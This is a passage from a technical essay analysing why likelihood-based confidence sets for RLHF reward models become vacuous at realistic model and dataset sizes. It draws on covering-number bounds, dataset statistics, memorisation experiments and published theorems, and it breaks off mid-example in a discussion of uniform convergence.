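The same is true for any number of responses. Every policy has zero gain under the constant reward, so if that reward is in the set, no policy can have a positive worst-case gain. The reference policy has zero gain under every reward function, so it is optimal, and the method can return it without having learned anything from the comparisons.

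Other policies could tie with the reference at exactly the threshold, but for any larger β the method ranks the reference strictly above every policy that has a non-zero gain under some reward function in the class. Multiplying that function's scores by a small positive or negative number keeps it in the class, at least for a network with real-valued output weights. If the number is small enough, the scaled function is close enough to constant to be in the confidence set too, and one of the two signs gives the policy a negative gain. In the example, the strict ranking holds a little above 58,000 nats.

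Neither result is in Zhan and colleagues' paper, but both are consistent with it. Their theorem guarantees that the chosen policy does no worse than the reference, and a method that returns the reference satisfies this trivially. The failure is safe in that sense, but the reference policy was already available without collecting any comparisons.

Their main guarantee compares the chosen policy with any target policy:

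$$J(\pi_{\text{target}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

J is the expected true reward, and C is a coverage coefficient. C is the largest ratio, over all functions in the class, of the average error on pairs of target and reference responses to the root-mean-square error on the dataset's pairs. It is at most 1 if the dataset contains exactly those target and reference pairs, but it can be very large or infinite if the target produces responses unlike any in the dataset.

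Even with C = 1, this guarantee becomes vacuous before the others. The expected rewards of any two policies differ by at most R, which is half the range that applied to errors in reward differences. Halving the range divides the threshold by four. With the factor of 1/4 from the conversion included, the guarantee is vacuous from about 500 nats, or 45 weights of 16 bits.

The table lists the thresholds in order for n = 300,000, R = 4 and a best fit that gives a probability of 80% on every pair. The radius equals log(2M/δ), so the table uses one scale for both.

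| Nats | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | The policy guarantee exceeds R | Published bound, with c = 12 and C = 1 |
| 2,000 | The bound on reward differences exceeds 2R | Published bound, with c = 12 |
| 58,000 | The constant reward enters, and the pessimistic method can return the reference | Definition of the set |
| 100,000 | The bound on probabilities exceeds 4 | Published bound, with c = 12 |
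| 250,000 | The best fit with its signs reversed enters | Definition of the set |
| 1,200,000 | The whole class is in the set | Definition of the set |

### Optimistic exploration

A developer who can still collect comparisons can use the confidence set to help decide which ones to request. Optimistic methods request comparisons of policies that might be good. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) keep every policy that is optimal under some reward function in the set. They then choose the two whose responses compare most differently across the set, and ask a person to compare the results. As comparisons accumulate, the set should shrink, and so should the list of candidate policies.

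This elimination stops when the set is too wide, at the same threshold as for pessimism. Multiplying a reward function by a small positive number makes it nearly constant but does not change which policy is optimal under it. So once β exceeds n(log 2 − λ), the set contains a scaled-down copy of every reward function in the class, and every policy that is optimal under any of them remains a candidate. In the example, this threshold is 58,000 nats, although the set does not contain the full class until β reaches 1.2 million.

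*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of candidate list, but its confidence set contains the functions whose reward differences on the data are close to those of the best fit, measured by the sum of squared errors. The set includes the constant reward once the radius reaches the sum of the squared gaps, which is 1.92 per comparison in the 80% example. The scaling argument then again applies if the effects of actions are known, as they are when a language model writes text.

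Ben Yahmed and colleagues do not keep a list of policies. Their algorithm picks the pair of responses with the largest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\hat r(y_1) + \hat r(y_2) + \omega(y_1,y_2),$$

where ω is the largest disagreement between two members of the set about the difference in reward. The bonus steers the algorithm towards comparisons that would be informative. When the set contains the whole class, the bonus is 2R for every pair on which the class can produce gaps of both R and −R. For a flexible network this is essentially every pair of different responses. A bonus that is the same everywhere has no effect on the choice, so the algorithm just compares the two responses with the highest estimates.

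They also publish an explicit radius, which is rare. Converted to R = 4, it is 2.5 plus 300 times a logarithm that includes the log covering number. Because of the multiplier of 300, a smaller logarithm is enough for the confidence set to include a given reward. With 300,000 comparisons and λ = 0.5, the set includes the constant reward when the logarithm reaches 193 nats and the whole class when it reaches 4,000. Zhan and colleagues' argument for a fixed dataset has a multiplier near 1, so most of the 300 probably comes from the proof technique.

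When the confidence set is too wide, a pessimistic method does nothing, while an optimistic one keeps collecting human comparisons without the guidance that was supposed to make those comparisons efficient.

### What implementations use instead

Implementations avoid these outcomes by not using the theoretical radius. Pace and colleagues tune the radius because its exact value cannot be estimated. They replace the confidence set with an ensemble of networks trained on different resamples of the data, and use the largest disagreement within the ensemble as the uncertainty. Yang, Hu and colleagues also use resampled ensembles. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on poor fit, with the developer choosing the penalty's strength.

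These substitutes can work well. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Pace and colleagues' method came within 20 points of the best possible return, on a 100-point scale, after about 225 comparisons. Choosing pairs from existing data by uncertainty alone took about 642. The theoretical set could not have guided either method. With 225 comparisons, a set with a radius of 156 nats always includes the constant reward, and a model with 14 weights of 16 bits each already exceeds that radius.

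But an ensemble lacks the guarantee that motivated the confidence set. Its few trained networks may all be far from the true reward function, and their predictions may be similar even where all of them are wrong. Pace and colleagues prove that their penalised objective is a lower bound on the true value only if the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, which the likelihood theory does not guarantee.

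*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) handles uncertainty about rewards without a confidence set. It penalises a policy for moving away from one that imitates expert demonstrations, and proves that this penalty can replace pessimism. Its guarantees for learning from preferences cover problems with finitely many states or linear structure, so they do not directly apply to a reward model with billions of parameters.

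## The calculation for reward models of one to seventy billion parameters

The running example of 8 billion parameters and 300,000 comparisons is close to current practice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on only about 290,000 comparisons, and it outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Real models and datasets vary widely around these values, and the comparisons are rarely independent.

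### Models and datasets

Liu and colleagues released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *WildReward* (2026) compares models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with others of 70 billion. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds its reward models on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The calculation uses three model sizes: 1 billion parameters with 16 layers, 8 billion with 32 layers, and 70 billion with 80 layers. Their widths are 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, the same as in Meta's Llama models of those sizes.

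The datasets differ in size by a factor of more than 600.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | People |
| Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K | 80,000 | People and language models |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 118,263 | People |
| Arena, Human-155k | 155,577 | Users of a public leaderboard |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 |
| Meta's collection for Llama 2 (2023) | Over 1 million | People |
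| SynPref-40M, curated part | 26 million | Mostly language models and reward models |

The figures for UltraFeedback and for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Datasets of around 100,000 comparisons are still in use. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train on the Arena set, mostly with a half-billion-parameter model.

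Some of these counts overstate n. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair, kept the three judgments that agreed best and averaged them. They excluded tied pairs from training, so their n is below 40,476. Their labels are also less noisy than a single person's choices, and the Bradley–Terry probabilities describe the preferences of a small filtered panel instead of an individual.

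The 26 million comparisons are further from the theory's assumptions. Liu and colleagues gathered about a million pairs in a first stage that involved human annotators. The second stage used no human labelling. They kept a pair if the current reward model's prediction matched its existing label, and otherwise used language models to judge it again. Whether a label was kept therefore depended on a model trained on other labels, so the comparisons are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. It is safest to treat 26 million as an upper limit on n.

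### Several pairs from one prompt

UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 scored the four together. Four responses make six pairs, which is how the dataset can produce 340,025 comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had 33,000 prompts with four to nine ranked responses each, which makes between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons.

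Pairs from a single ranking partly determine one another. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third comparison adds no information. If that pair were judged independently, the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 1 between neighbours predicts that C would be preferred to A 12% of the time. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, so one ranking can convey at most 12.8 nats, compared with 25.0 nats for 36 pairs judged independently. The pairs also share errors, since an annotator who overrates one response affects all eight comparisons that include it, and one who misreads the prompt may affect all 36.

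The InstructGPT team found that shuffling the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. They instead put all the comparisons from each prompt in the same training step and averaged their losses. Lambert adds that without this averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate training.

The same averaging fixes the likelihood argument. The union bound relied on the likelihood ratio exp(ℓ(r) − ℓ(r\*)) having mean 1, which can fail when outcomes depend on each other. For example, counting one comparison twice squares its ratio, and the mean of the square exceeds 1 whenever r and r\* give its outcomes different probabilities.

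We can average the log-ratios within each prompt instead of adding them. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so the exponential of each prompt's average has mean at most 1, however strongly the prompt's pairs depend on each other. This requires only that each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley–Terry model and that different prompts are independent. The radius has the same form as before, but n is now the number of prompts.

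For UltraFeedback this lowers n from 340,025 to 63,967. The lower count is somewhat strict, because six pairs contain more information than one. The appropriate n is probably between the two, and a factor of five makes little difference to the results below.

### Nats per comparison

The table gives the log covering number for n = 300,000, with nats per comparison in brackets. Unspecified constants are set to 1, the largest reward difference R is 4, and the tolerance is 1/n. The input length is 16,384 tokens, matching the 16K limit Liu and colleagues used.

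| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, LW log(TW) | 4.9 × 10¹¹ (1.6 million) | 8.3 × 10¹² (28 million) | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ (650 million) |
| ReLU network, WL log W | 3.3 × 10¹¹ (1.1 million) | 5.8 × 10¹² (19 million) | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ (470 million) |
| Grid over weights, Shen's formula | 1.5 × 10¹¹ (510,000) | 2.5 × 10¹² (8.2 million) | 5.6 × 10¹³ (190 million) |
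| Stored 16-bit weights | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ (37,000) | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ (300,000) | 7.8 × 10¹¹ (2.6 million) |
| Grid over outputs | 4.4 × 10⁶ (15) | 4.4 × 10⁶ (15) | 4.4 × 10⁶ (15) |

The first two rows use the capacity itself as the log covering number. The first row is the bound that Yang and colleagues prove for hard attention. Converting either capacity properly would multiply it by about 15, so these two rows make the theory's bounds look tighter than they are.

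A radius of log 2, or 0.69 nats per comparison, is enough for the likelihood confidence set to include the constant reward function, and 4 nats per comparison is enough for it to include the whole class. Every entry in the table exceeds both thresholds, even the one for the grid over outputs, which does not give a valid radius.

The 0.69 threshold assumes a network that fits every label perfectly. Human agreement rates give a more realistic value. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally clear, people would choose the better response about 84% of the time, close to the 80% assumed in the running example. The best possible loss would then be about 0.45 nats, and the threshold for the constant reward would fall to about 0.25 nats per comparison. The calculations below use the more lenient 0.69.

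Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters multiplies the 16-bit count by 70 but WL log W by about 420, because the larger model also has five times as many layers. The choice of method affects the result about as much as the choice of model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the hard-attention figure is 94 times the 16-bit count.

In the 16-bit row, the log covering number is 16W log 2 and the threshold is n log 2, so log 2 cancels. The constant reward is therefore certain to be in the set if the weights take up more bits than there are comparisons. This makes sense because a comparison has two possible outcomes and so can convey at most one bit. The labels of 300,000 comparisons fit in 37.5 kilobytes, while 8 billion 16-bit weights take 16 gigabytes, about 427,000 times as much.

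Actual pairings of models and datasets often have a higher ratio of bits to comparisons than the example. The ratio is at least 28 million bits per comparison for the 70-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference. It is about 610,000 for the version of Cui and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone. For InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the ratio is about 81,000 even if every prompt had nine responses and all 36 pairs were independent. It is about 51,000 for the half-billion-parameter model that Driss and colleagues trained on the full Arena set.

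### Tens of millions of comparisons

The 26 million curated comparisons are 87 times as many as in the running example. They lower the figures for the 8-billion-parameter network considerably, but the figures are still far too high.

| Method, 8 billion parameters | Nats per comparison, n = 300,000 | Nats per comparison, n = 26 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, LW log(TW) | 28 million | 320,000 |
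| ReLU network, WL log W | 19 million | 220,000 |
| Grid over weights, Shen's formula | 8.2 million | 96,000 |
| Stored 16-bit weights | 300,000 | 3,400 |
| Grid over outputs | 15 | 19 |

The last row goes up because the tolerance is 1/n. A larger dataset needs a finer grid, so more data makes the bound per comparison slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the 26 million pairs plus some of the 14 million they had discarded, with the labels of the added pairs reversed. Even if all 40 million counted as independent comparisons, the 16-bit figure would be 2,200 nats per comparison. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has the lowest ratio of parameters to comparisons of any pairing here. With 26 million comparisons, its 16-bit count is 256 nats per comparison, which is 369 times the threshold for the constant reward and 64 times the level at which the whole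 class is in the set.

Combining a smaller model with a larger dataset therefore still leaves the lowest count hundreds of times too high. In an ablation by Liu and colleagues, benchmark scores kept rising as they added curated pairs, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the initial model. The theoretical radius cannot distinguish these two cases because it depends on n but not on label quality.

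### How large a network the data would support

Reversing the calculation gives the largest network whose radius stays below log 2 per comparison. With 16-bit weights, this network has n/16 parameters. The other two columns assume 32 layers.

| Comparisons | Stored 16-bit weights | Grid over weights | WL log W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2,500 parameters | 370 | 170 |
| 300,000 | 19,000 | 2,000 | 950 |
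| 26 million | 1.6 million | 100,000 | 52,000 |

A 32-layer network with 950 parameters has about five units per layer. The 16-bit limit of 19,000 parameters is less than five times the size of the output layer that turns an 8-billion-parameter model's final vector into a score. In any transformer that processes ordinary text, the table of token vectors alone is many times larger than this limit.

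We can instead keep the 8-billion-parameter network and calculate how many comparisons it needs. The 16-bit count gives 1.3 × 10¹¹, which is 3,200 times the size of SynPref-40M and equal to 16 comparisons from every person alive. WL log W gives 8 × 10¹², or about a thousand per person. By the 16-bit count, a 70-billion-parameter network would need 1.1 × 10¹² comparisons.

Passing this test means only that the constant reward is no longer certain to be in the set. A useful guarantee needs far more data. With c = 12, as in the earlier calculations, and the 16-bit count, the 8-billion-parameter network would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ comparisons to limit the root-mean-square error in preference probability to 0.05, and about 3 × 10¹⁵ to limit the error in reward differences to 0.5.

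### A published theorem for deep reward models

Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee specifically for reward models that are deep ReLU networks. Part of it bounds the stochastic error, which is the gap between a reward function's average log-likelihood on the data and its expected value on new comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every network in the class is at most

$$b\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\left(c_3\sqrt{|A|\,WL\,\log\frac{k\,\big((L+1)|A|n\big)^{1/L}}{(k!)^{1/W}}}+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\right).$$

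Here k is the width, c₃ is an unspecified constant, and b is the largest absolute value of a log-probability, which is 4.02 when R = 4. |A| is the number of possible responses, which can be set to 1 for a network that reads the response as input. (The main text multiplies the two square roots inside the brackets, but the proof adds them.)

An intermediate step in the proof has explicit constants and shows that, up to a negligible term, the gap is at most b√(2 log(2N/δ)/n), where N is the covering number from Shen's formula. For the 8-billion-parameter network and 300,000 comparisons, this bound is about 16,000 nats per comparison. The true gap cannot exceed 4 nats, because every log-probability is between −4.02 and −0.02. Substituting the 16-bit count lowers the bound to about 3,100 nats, and using Shen's formula with 26 million comparisons gives about 1,800. With Shen's formula, the bound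 does not fall below 4 nats until n reaches about 5 × 10¹².

This bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the log-likelihoods, so it shrinks only as one over the square root of n and is much weaker than the bound of Zhan and colleagues. Luo and colleagues double the gap to limit how far the trained network falls short of the true reward function. In the 80% example, the constant reward falls short by 0.193 nats per comparison. At n = 300,000, the theorem guarantees that a trained network does better only if the log covering number is at most about 87 nats, enough for seven 16-bit weights. The inequality of Zhan and colleagues rules out the constant reward for log covering numbers up to 9,000 nats.

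### The prescribed width and depth

A small network may be unable to represent the true reward function, while a large one has a large stochastic error. Luo and colleagues balance the two by choosing the network's size from n, the number of input features q and the smoothness s of the true reward function. For s below 1, meaning that the reward changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs raised to the power s, their prescription is

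$$\text{width} = 114\,q, \qquad \text{depth} = 21\,n^{a}\,\big\lceil \log_2(8n^{a})\big\rceil, \qquad a = \frac{q}{2q+4s}.$$

The exponent a is slightly below 1/2 and width does not depend on n, so depth and the number of parameters both grow roughly as √n. Their product, WL, grows slightly more slowly than n, so WL/n shrinks as n grows, as every calculation in this section requires. However, the constants are enormous.

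With 10 features, s = 1/2 and 16,384 comparisons, the formula gives a width of 1,140 and a depth of about 17,000, or 22 billion parameters. For this network, WL log k is about 10¹¹ nats per comparison. Because WL/n shrinks only as n to the power −0.09, the stochastic error bound would become useful for this architecture only with more than 10¹⁵⁰ comparisons.

Text has many more features. For a single vector of 4,096 numbers and n = 300,000 comparisons, the theorem prescribes a network 467,000 units wide and 149,000 layers deep, with about 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters. The main term in the error guarantee is proportional to n^(−s/(q+2s)), apart from logarithms. At n = 300,000 this factor is 0.998, about 0.2% below its value at n = 1. Halving it would take 2⁸¹⁹⁴ times as many comparisons. The theorem is valid as a statement about growth rates, but it gives no practical guidance on how large a reward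 model for text should be.

The guarantee also requires that people compare the possible responses with each other often enough. The error bound is divided by a measure of how well the comparisons connect the responses. This measure is at most 2/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of possible responses, so dividing by it greatly increases the bound when the responses include the very large number of possible texts, though not when there are only two.

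Luo and colleagues bound regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. Their bound is a constant times the squared reward error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the best response usually wins by a clear margin. With the constant set to 1, a squared error of 0.001 gives a regret of 0.1 at α = 0, 0.03 at α = 1/2, and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1. Clear preferences therefore reduce the regret from a given reward error, but they do not reduce the capacity term, because α appears only in the conversion from reward error to regret.

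### An experiment with 16,384 comparisons

Luo and colleagues used synthetic data to test the effect of network size. Each prompt was a list of 10 random numbers between 0 and 1, with two possible responses. The true reward of the first response was 2 sin(4z), where z was a randomly weighted sum of the sines of those 10 numbers. The second response had the negative of that reward, so the difference between the two rewards stayed between −4 and 4, as in the running example. The simulated preferences followed either the Bradley–Terry or the Thurstone model.

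They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each configuration 50 times. They report parameter counts from 64 to about 20 million. (A network with both the largest width and the largest depth would have about 200 million, so the reported range probably leaves out some combinations.)

Regret fell at first as the networks became wider and deeper, then rose for the largest ones. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to better approximation and the rise to stochastic error. They found the same pattern with two other reward functions. This is direct evidence that excess capacity can hurt a reward model, at least one trained from scratch on a small dataset.

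However, the experiment does not support the theoretical break-even sizes. With 16,384 comparisons, the 16-bit count gives a limit of 1,024 parameters, and the largest reported network is nearly 20,000 times bigger. Luo and colleagues found that a broad range of architectures had similar regret, close to the lowest. We would not expect this if a network became uninformative soon after crossing the threshold.

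A second experiment used a network of width 64 and depth 4, with roughly 10,000 parameters, about ten times the break-even size. Luo and colleagues replaced between 10% and 80% of the preference probabilities with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, making those choices close to coin flips. Regret was significantly lower and less variable when fewer comparisons were corrupted. The network was therefore learning from the labels, even though a confidence set with the theoretical radius would have contained the constant reward.

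The later rise in regret that Luo and colleagues observed does not appear in the published results for large reward models. Liu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models, all far beyond the break-even size, on the same 26 million comparisons. Their average scores on seven benchmarks were 70.9 for 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 for 1.7 billion, 77.8 for 4 billion and 79.3 for 8 billion. However, benchmark accuracy is not the same as regret, and these models started from pretrained language models, which generally represent text better when they are larger.

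## Whether the excess width comes from loose proofs or from missing data

The confidence sets could be so wide for two reasons. The theoretical radius may be far larger than necessary, so that a better proof would shrink the sets. The comparisons may also leave the reward undetermined within the full class of functions the network can compute, which no proof could fix. The first explanation is at least partly right, since two valid ways of counting the same 8-billion-parameter network give results that differ by a factor of 28. The second needs a separate argument, and the simplest one sets the radius to zero.

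### A confidence set with zero radius

At β = 0, the likelihood confidence set contains only the reward functions in the class that best fit the comparisons. Suppose the data consist of 300,000 comparisons between 600,000 different responses, and a new comparison is between two responses outside the data. Suppose also that the network can give each of these 600,002 responses either the highest allowed score, R/2, or the lowest, −R/2, in any combination.

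A function that gives R/2 to every preferred response and −R/2 to every rejected one has the largest allowed gap in the right direction on all 300,000 comparisons, so no function in the class has a higher log-likelihood. The scores of the two new responses do not affect the log-likelihood. The set therefore contains one function that scores the first new response R above the second and another that scores it R below. Their score differences are 2R apart, which is the trivial range.

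A better constant would not fix this, because β is already as small as it can be, and is even too small to include the true reward function. In the 80% example, the true function has an average loss of 0.50 nats, compared with 0.018 for a function that memorises every choice. Over 300,000 comparisons, the true function's total loss is about 145,000 nats higher, so any radius large enough to include it also includes every function that memorised the data.

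The average error can be just as bad. If the network is large enough to represent the reverse of the true reward plus a list of exceptions, it can score the observed responses according to their labels and reverse the true reward everywhere else. This function is also in the zero-radius set. On almost every new comparison it reverses the preference probability, so it predicts 20% where people prefer a response 80% of the time.

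Suppose a developer uses the pessimistic method to choose among 16 new responses to a prompt, with a random pick as the reference. If the network can also give these 16 responses any combination of scores, then for each response the set contains a function that scores it −R/2 and each of the others R/2. Choosing any one response therefore has a worst-case gain over the reference of −15R/16, or −3.75 when R = 4. A random pick has a gain of zero, so the method keeps picking at random.

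The comparisons do constrain some pairs. If people preferred A to B and B to C, and no other comparison involves these responses, every function in the zero-radius set ranks A above C. But developers use reward models mainly to score newly written responses, which don't appear in any of the comparisons.

All this assumes that the network can fit arbitrary labels on the observed responses and a few more. Known constructions show that ReLU networks with real-valued weights can do this, though the weights often need extreme precision. Whether ordinary networks can do it is an empirical question.

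### How much networks can memorise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. Gradient descent fitted the random labels perfectly with the same settings used for the real ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, test error rose to 90%, the rate for random guessing.

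*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that a simple class of functions cannot explain why the networks do well on real labels. If training could reach only such a class, the same networks would have had a high training error on random labels, and they did not.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much transformers could memorise by training them on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The researchers increased the number of sequences until the total memorised stopped rising.

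Morris and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit. They call their measurements lower bounds because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

A comparison label contains at most one bit. At 3.51 bits per parameter, the labels of 300,000 comparisons would fill about 85,000 parameters, or one in every 94,000 parameters of an 8-billion-parameter network.

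Storing labels differs slightly from storing tokens, because the network has to recognise the input before it can recall the label. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower capacity for random labels, about 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, measured on small transformers. The table applies both rates to real model and dataset sizes, which is a large extrapolation.

| Parameters | Comparisons | Stored bits per comparison (16 per parameter) | Capacity per comparison, random tokens (3.51) | Capacity per comparison, random labels (0.78) |
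|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26 million | 369 | 81 | 18 |
| 8 billion | 26 million | 4,900 | 1,080 | 240 |
| 8 billion | 300,000 | 427,000 | 94,000 | 21,000 |
| 70 billion | 40,476 | 28 million | 6.1 million | 1.3 million |

Every entry is well above the one bit that a label needs. The table also roughly shows how much of the excess comes from loose proofs. For the 8-billion-parameter network, the 16-bit count is 4.6 times the capacity measured with random tokens, and LW log(TW) is about 400 times that capacity. A perfect count of what the network can memorise might therefore reduce the radius by a factor between 5 and a few hundred, or somewhat more if capacity is measured with random labels. With 300,000 comparisons, the remaining capacity would still be tens of thousands of times what the labels could fill.

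### Reward models trained on random preferences

Experiments on reward models themselves are less clear, because standard training is short. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2, whose 8,677 training examples record the strength of each preference as well as its direction. When every label was replaced at random, five passes through the data barely improved the model's fit to the training labels. Its accuracy on the standard RewardBench benchmark was 53%, close to chance, compared with 84% after training on the original labels.

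This is evidence against easy memorisation at ordinary training lengths. Five passes over 8,677 examples amount to about 43,000 presentations, whereas Morris and colleagues' models processed two billion sequences, repeating each hundreds of times or more. The result therefore does not rule out that some setting of the weights fits the random labels.

With real labels, a model can memorise some of its training data in five passes. An 8-billion-parameter model in the same work predicted the exact strength of preference for 60% of its training examples but only 30% of test examples.

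In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, after swapping a share of the labels. When half were swapped at random, which leaves the labels with no information about preference, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell to chance. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports the same drop. Wu's models trained on each comparison only once, so the experiment does not test what they could memorise.

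After training on coin-flip labels, which carry no information about which response is better, scores still tended to rise with response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The data did not favour longer responses, so this preference must come from the pretrained network or the training procedure.

Longer training on real preferences leads to memorisation. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model trained on HH-RLHF improved on both training and validation data during the first pass. In later passes it kept improving on the training data, while test performance levelled off and then declined slightly. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, attributes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass over the same data to memorisation. Cohere therefore trains its reward model in two stages that use different data.

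Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation for each comparison separately. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, with each comparison included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They then compared the probability the models gave to the human choice with and without that comparison in the training data. For most comparisons the probability was high in both cases, and strongly memorised comparisons were rare. Ordinary training therefore produces functions very different from those in the zero-radius argument, which are correct only on the data.

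Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models relied on shortcuts specific to the dataset, such as which language model had written a response. A shortcut like this can predict held-out comparisons from the same dataset but fail on other data.

Disagreement between trained models is a more direct sign that the data leave the reward undetermined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that 25 reward models had similar accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data, and diverged more if they started from different pretraining runs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten output layers with 2,048 trainable parameters each, attached to one shared network, gave the same responses scores that differed by more than constant offsets could explain. Neither study found disagreement close to the full range of 2R, but both compared functions that training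 actually produces.

### What worst-case lower bounds prove

A large VC dimension has a precise consequence for learning. Take v inputs that the class shatters, draw training inputs from them uniformly, and label each of the v inputs with a coin flip. A learner that has seen at most n of them can only guess the rest, so its average error is at least

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{n}{v}\right).$$

The average error over all labellings is 25% when n = v/2, and within 0.002 percentage points of 50% when v = 10 billion and n = 300,000. Every learner therefore does at least this badly on some labelling, and because the class shatters the inputs, some function in the class produces that labelling.

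This holds for any learner, but the labels are designed to have no pattern, whereas human preferences do have patterns. Even with 30% of the training labels swapped, Wu's 86-million-parameter model predicted more than 61% of held-out choices correctly, which would be very unlikely if those choices resembled coin flips. Digit-packing networks show that the class contains functions nobody could learn from this much data, but not that people's actual reward function is one of them.

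The same distinction applies to the theory of learnability. In the standard definition, a class is learnable if some sample size is enough for every data distribution. For classification, this is equivalent to uniform convergence, meaning that training error approaches true error for all functions in the class at once. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that an algorithm can do well on simple distributions even when the class is not learnable in this strict sense. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the equivalence does not guarantee that uniform convergence can explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution.

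The zero-radius argument applies to real comparisons with human labels, not only to unfavourable distributions, as long as the network can memorise the labelled comparisons. But the argument is about the confidence set, and a trained model can be accurate even when that set also contains its opposite.

### The part of the class that training reaches

One could object that the full class is irrelevant because training starts from a pretrained language model and changes it only slightly. Training can therefore reach only a small part of the class, which probably excludes functions that reverse the true reward outside the data.

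Some evidence supports this. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT, an early pretrained transformer, spent a long phase of fine-tuning fitting the general pattern and ignoring individual mislabelled examples. The paper attributes this mostly to pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter reward model that failed to fit random labels in five passes is another example.

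The objection may well be correct as a description of training, but a guarantee has to specify the reachable part and bound its size. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) provides relevant measurements for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Tan, Du and Feng trained adapters on a small model to memorise random sequences, using the method of Morris and colleagues, and found capacities of 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

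An adapter with 550,000 trainable parameters, attached to a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, stored about 1.2 million bits, and the total was still rising when the run ended. To store that much, the adapter must be able to represent at least 2 to the power of 1.2 million different functions, or about 840,000 nats on a log scale. With 300,000 comparisons, the confidence set is certain to include the constant reward once its radius reaches about 208,000 nats. If an adapter for a reward model has similar capacity, a radius that covers every function it can represent is already too large to exclude the constant reward.

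Pretraining reduced capacity only slightly. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapters to a network with random frozen weights and added one number to scale its outputs. Most of the adapters stored 2% to 7% more per parameter than they did on the pretrained network. By contrast, *Memorization for Good* (2023) had reported that a pretrained GPT-2 could memorise random data with only 1,000 free parameters, which a randomly initialised network could not do efficiently. The scale of the outputs may explain part of the difference. Without the added number, Tan and colleagues' random network supported only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 for the pretrained one.

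These adapters trained for thousands of steps on data with no pattern. A single pass over real preferences probably reaches far fewer functions. A bound that used this fact would have to depend on the training procedure and the distribution of comparisons as well as the architecture.

### Uniform convergence on the functions training selects

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, apply this restriction as tightly as possible. A two-sided uniform convergence bound covers the largest difference, in either direction, between a function's training error and its test error. They apply it only to functions that gradient descent selects for a given distribution and that have a test error of at most ε. In their examples the bound is still at least 1 − ε, which is almost the largest possible value.

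Their linear example shows how this can happen. Each input has a weak signal and strong random noise spread over many dimensions. Gradient descent learns the signal, but the weights also retain a trace of each training point's noise. Suppose the signal adds 1 to the margin by which a point is correctly classified, and a training point's own noise adds 8.

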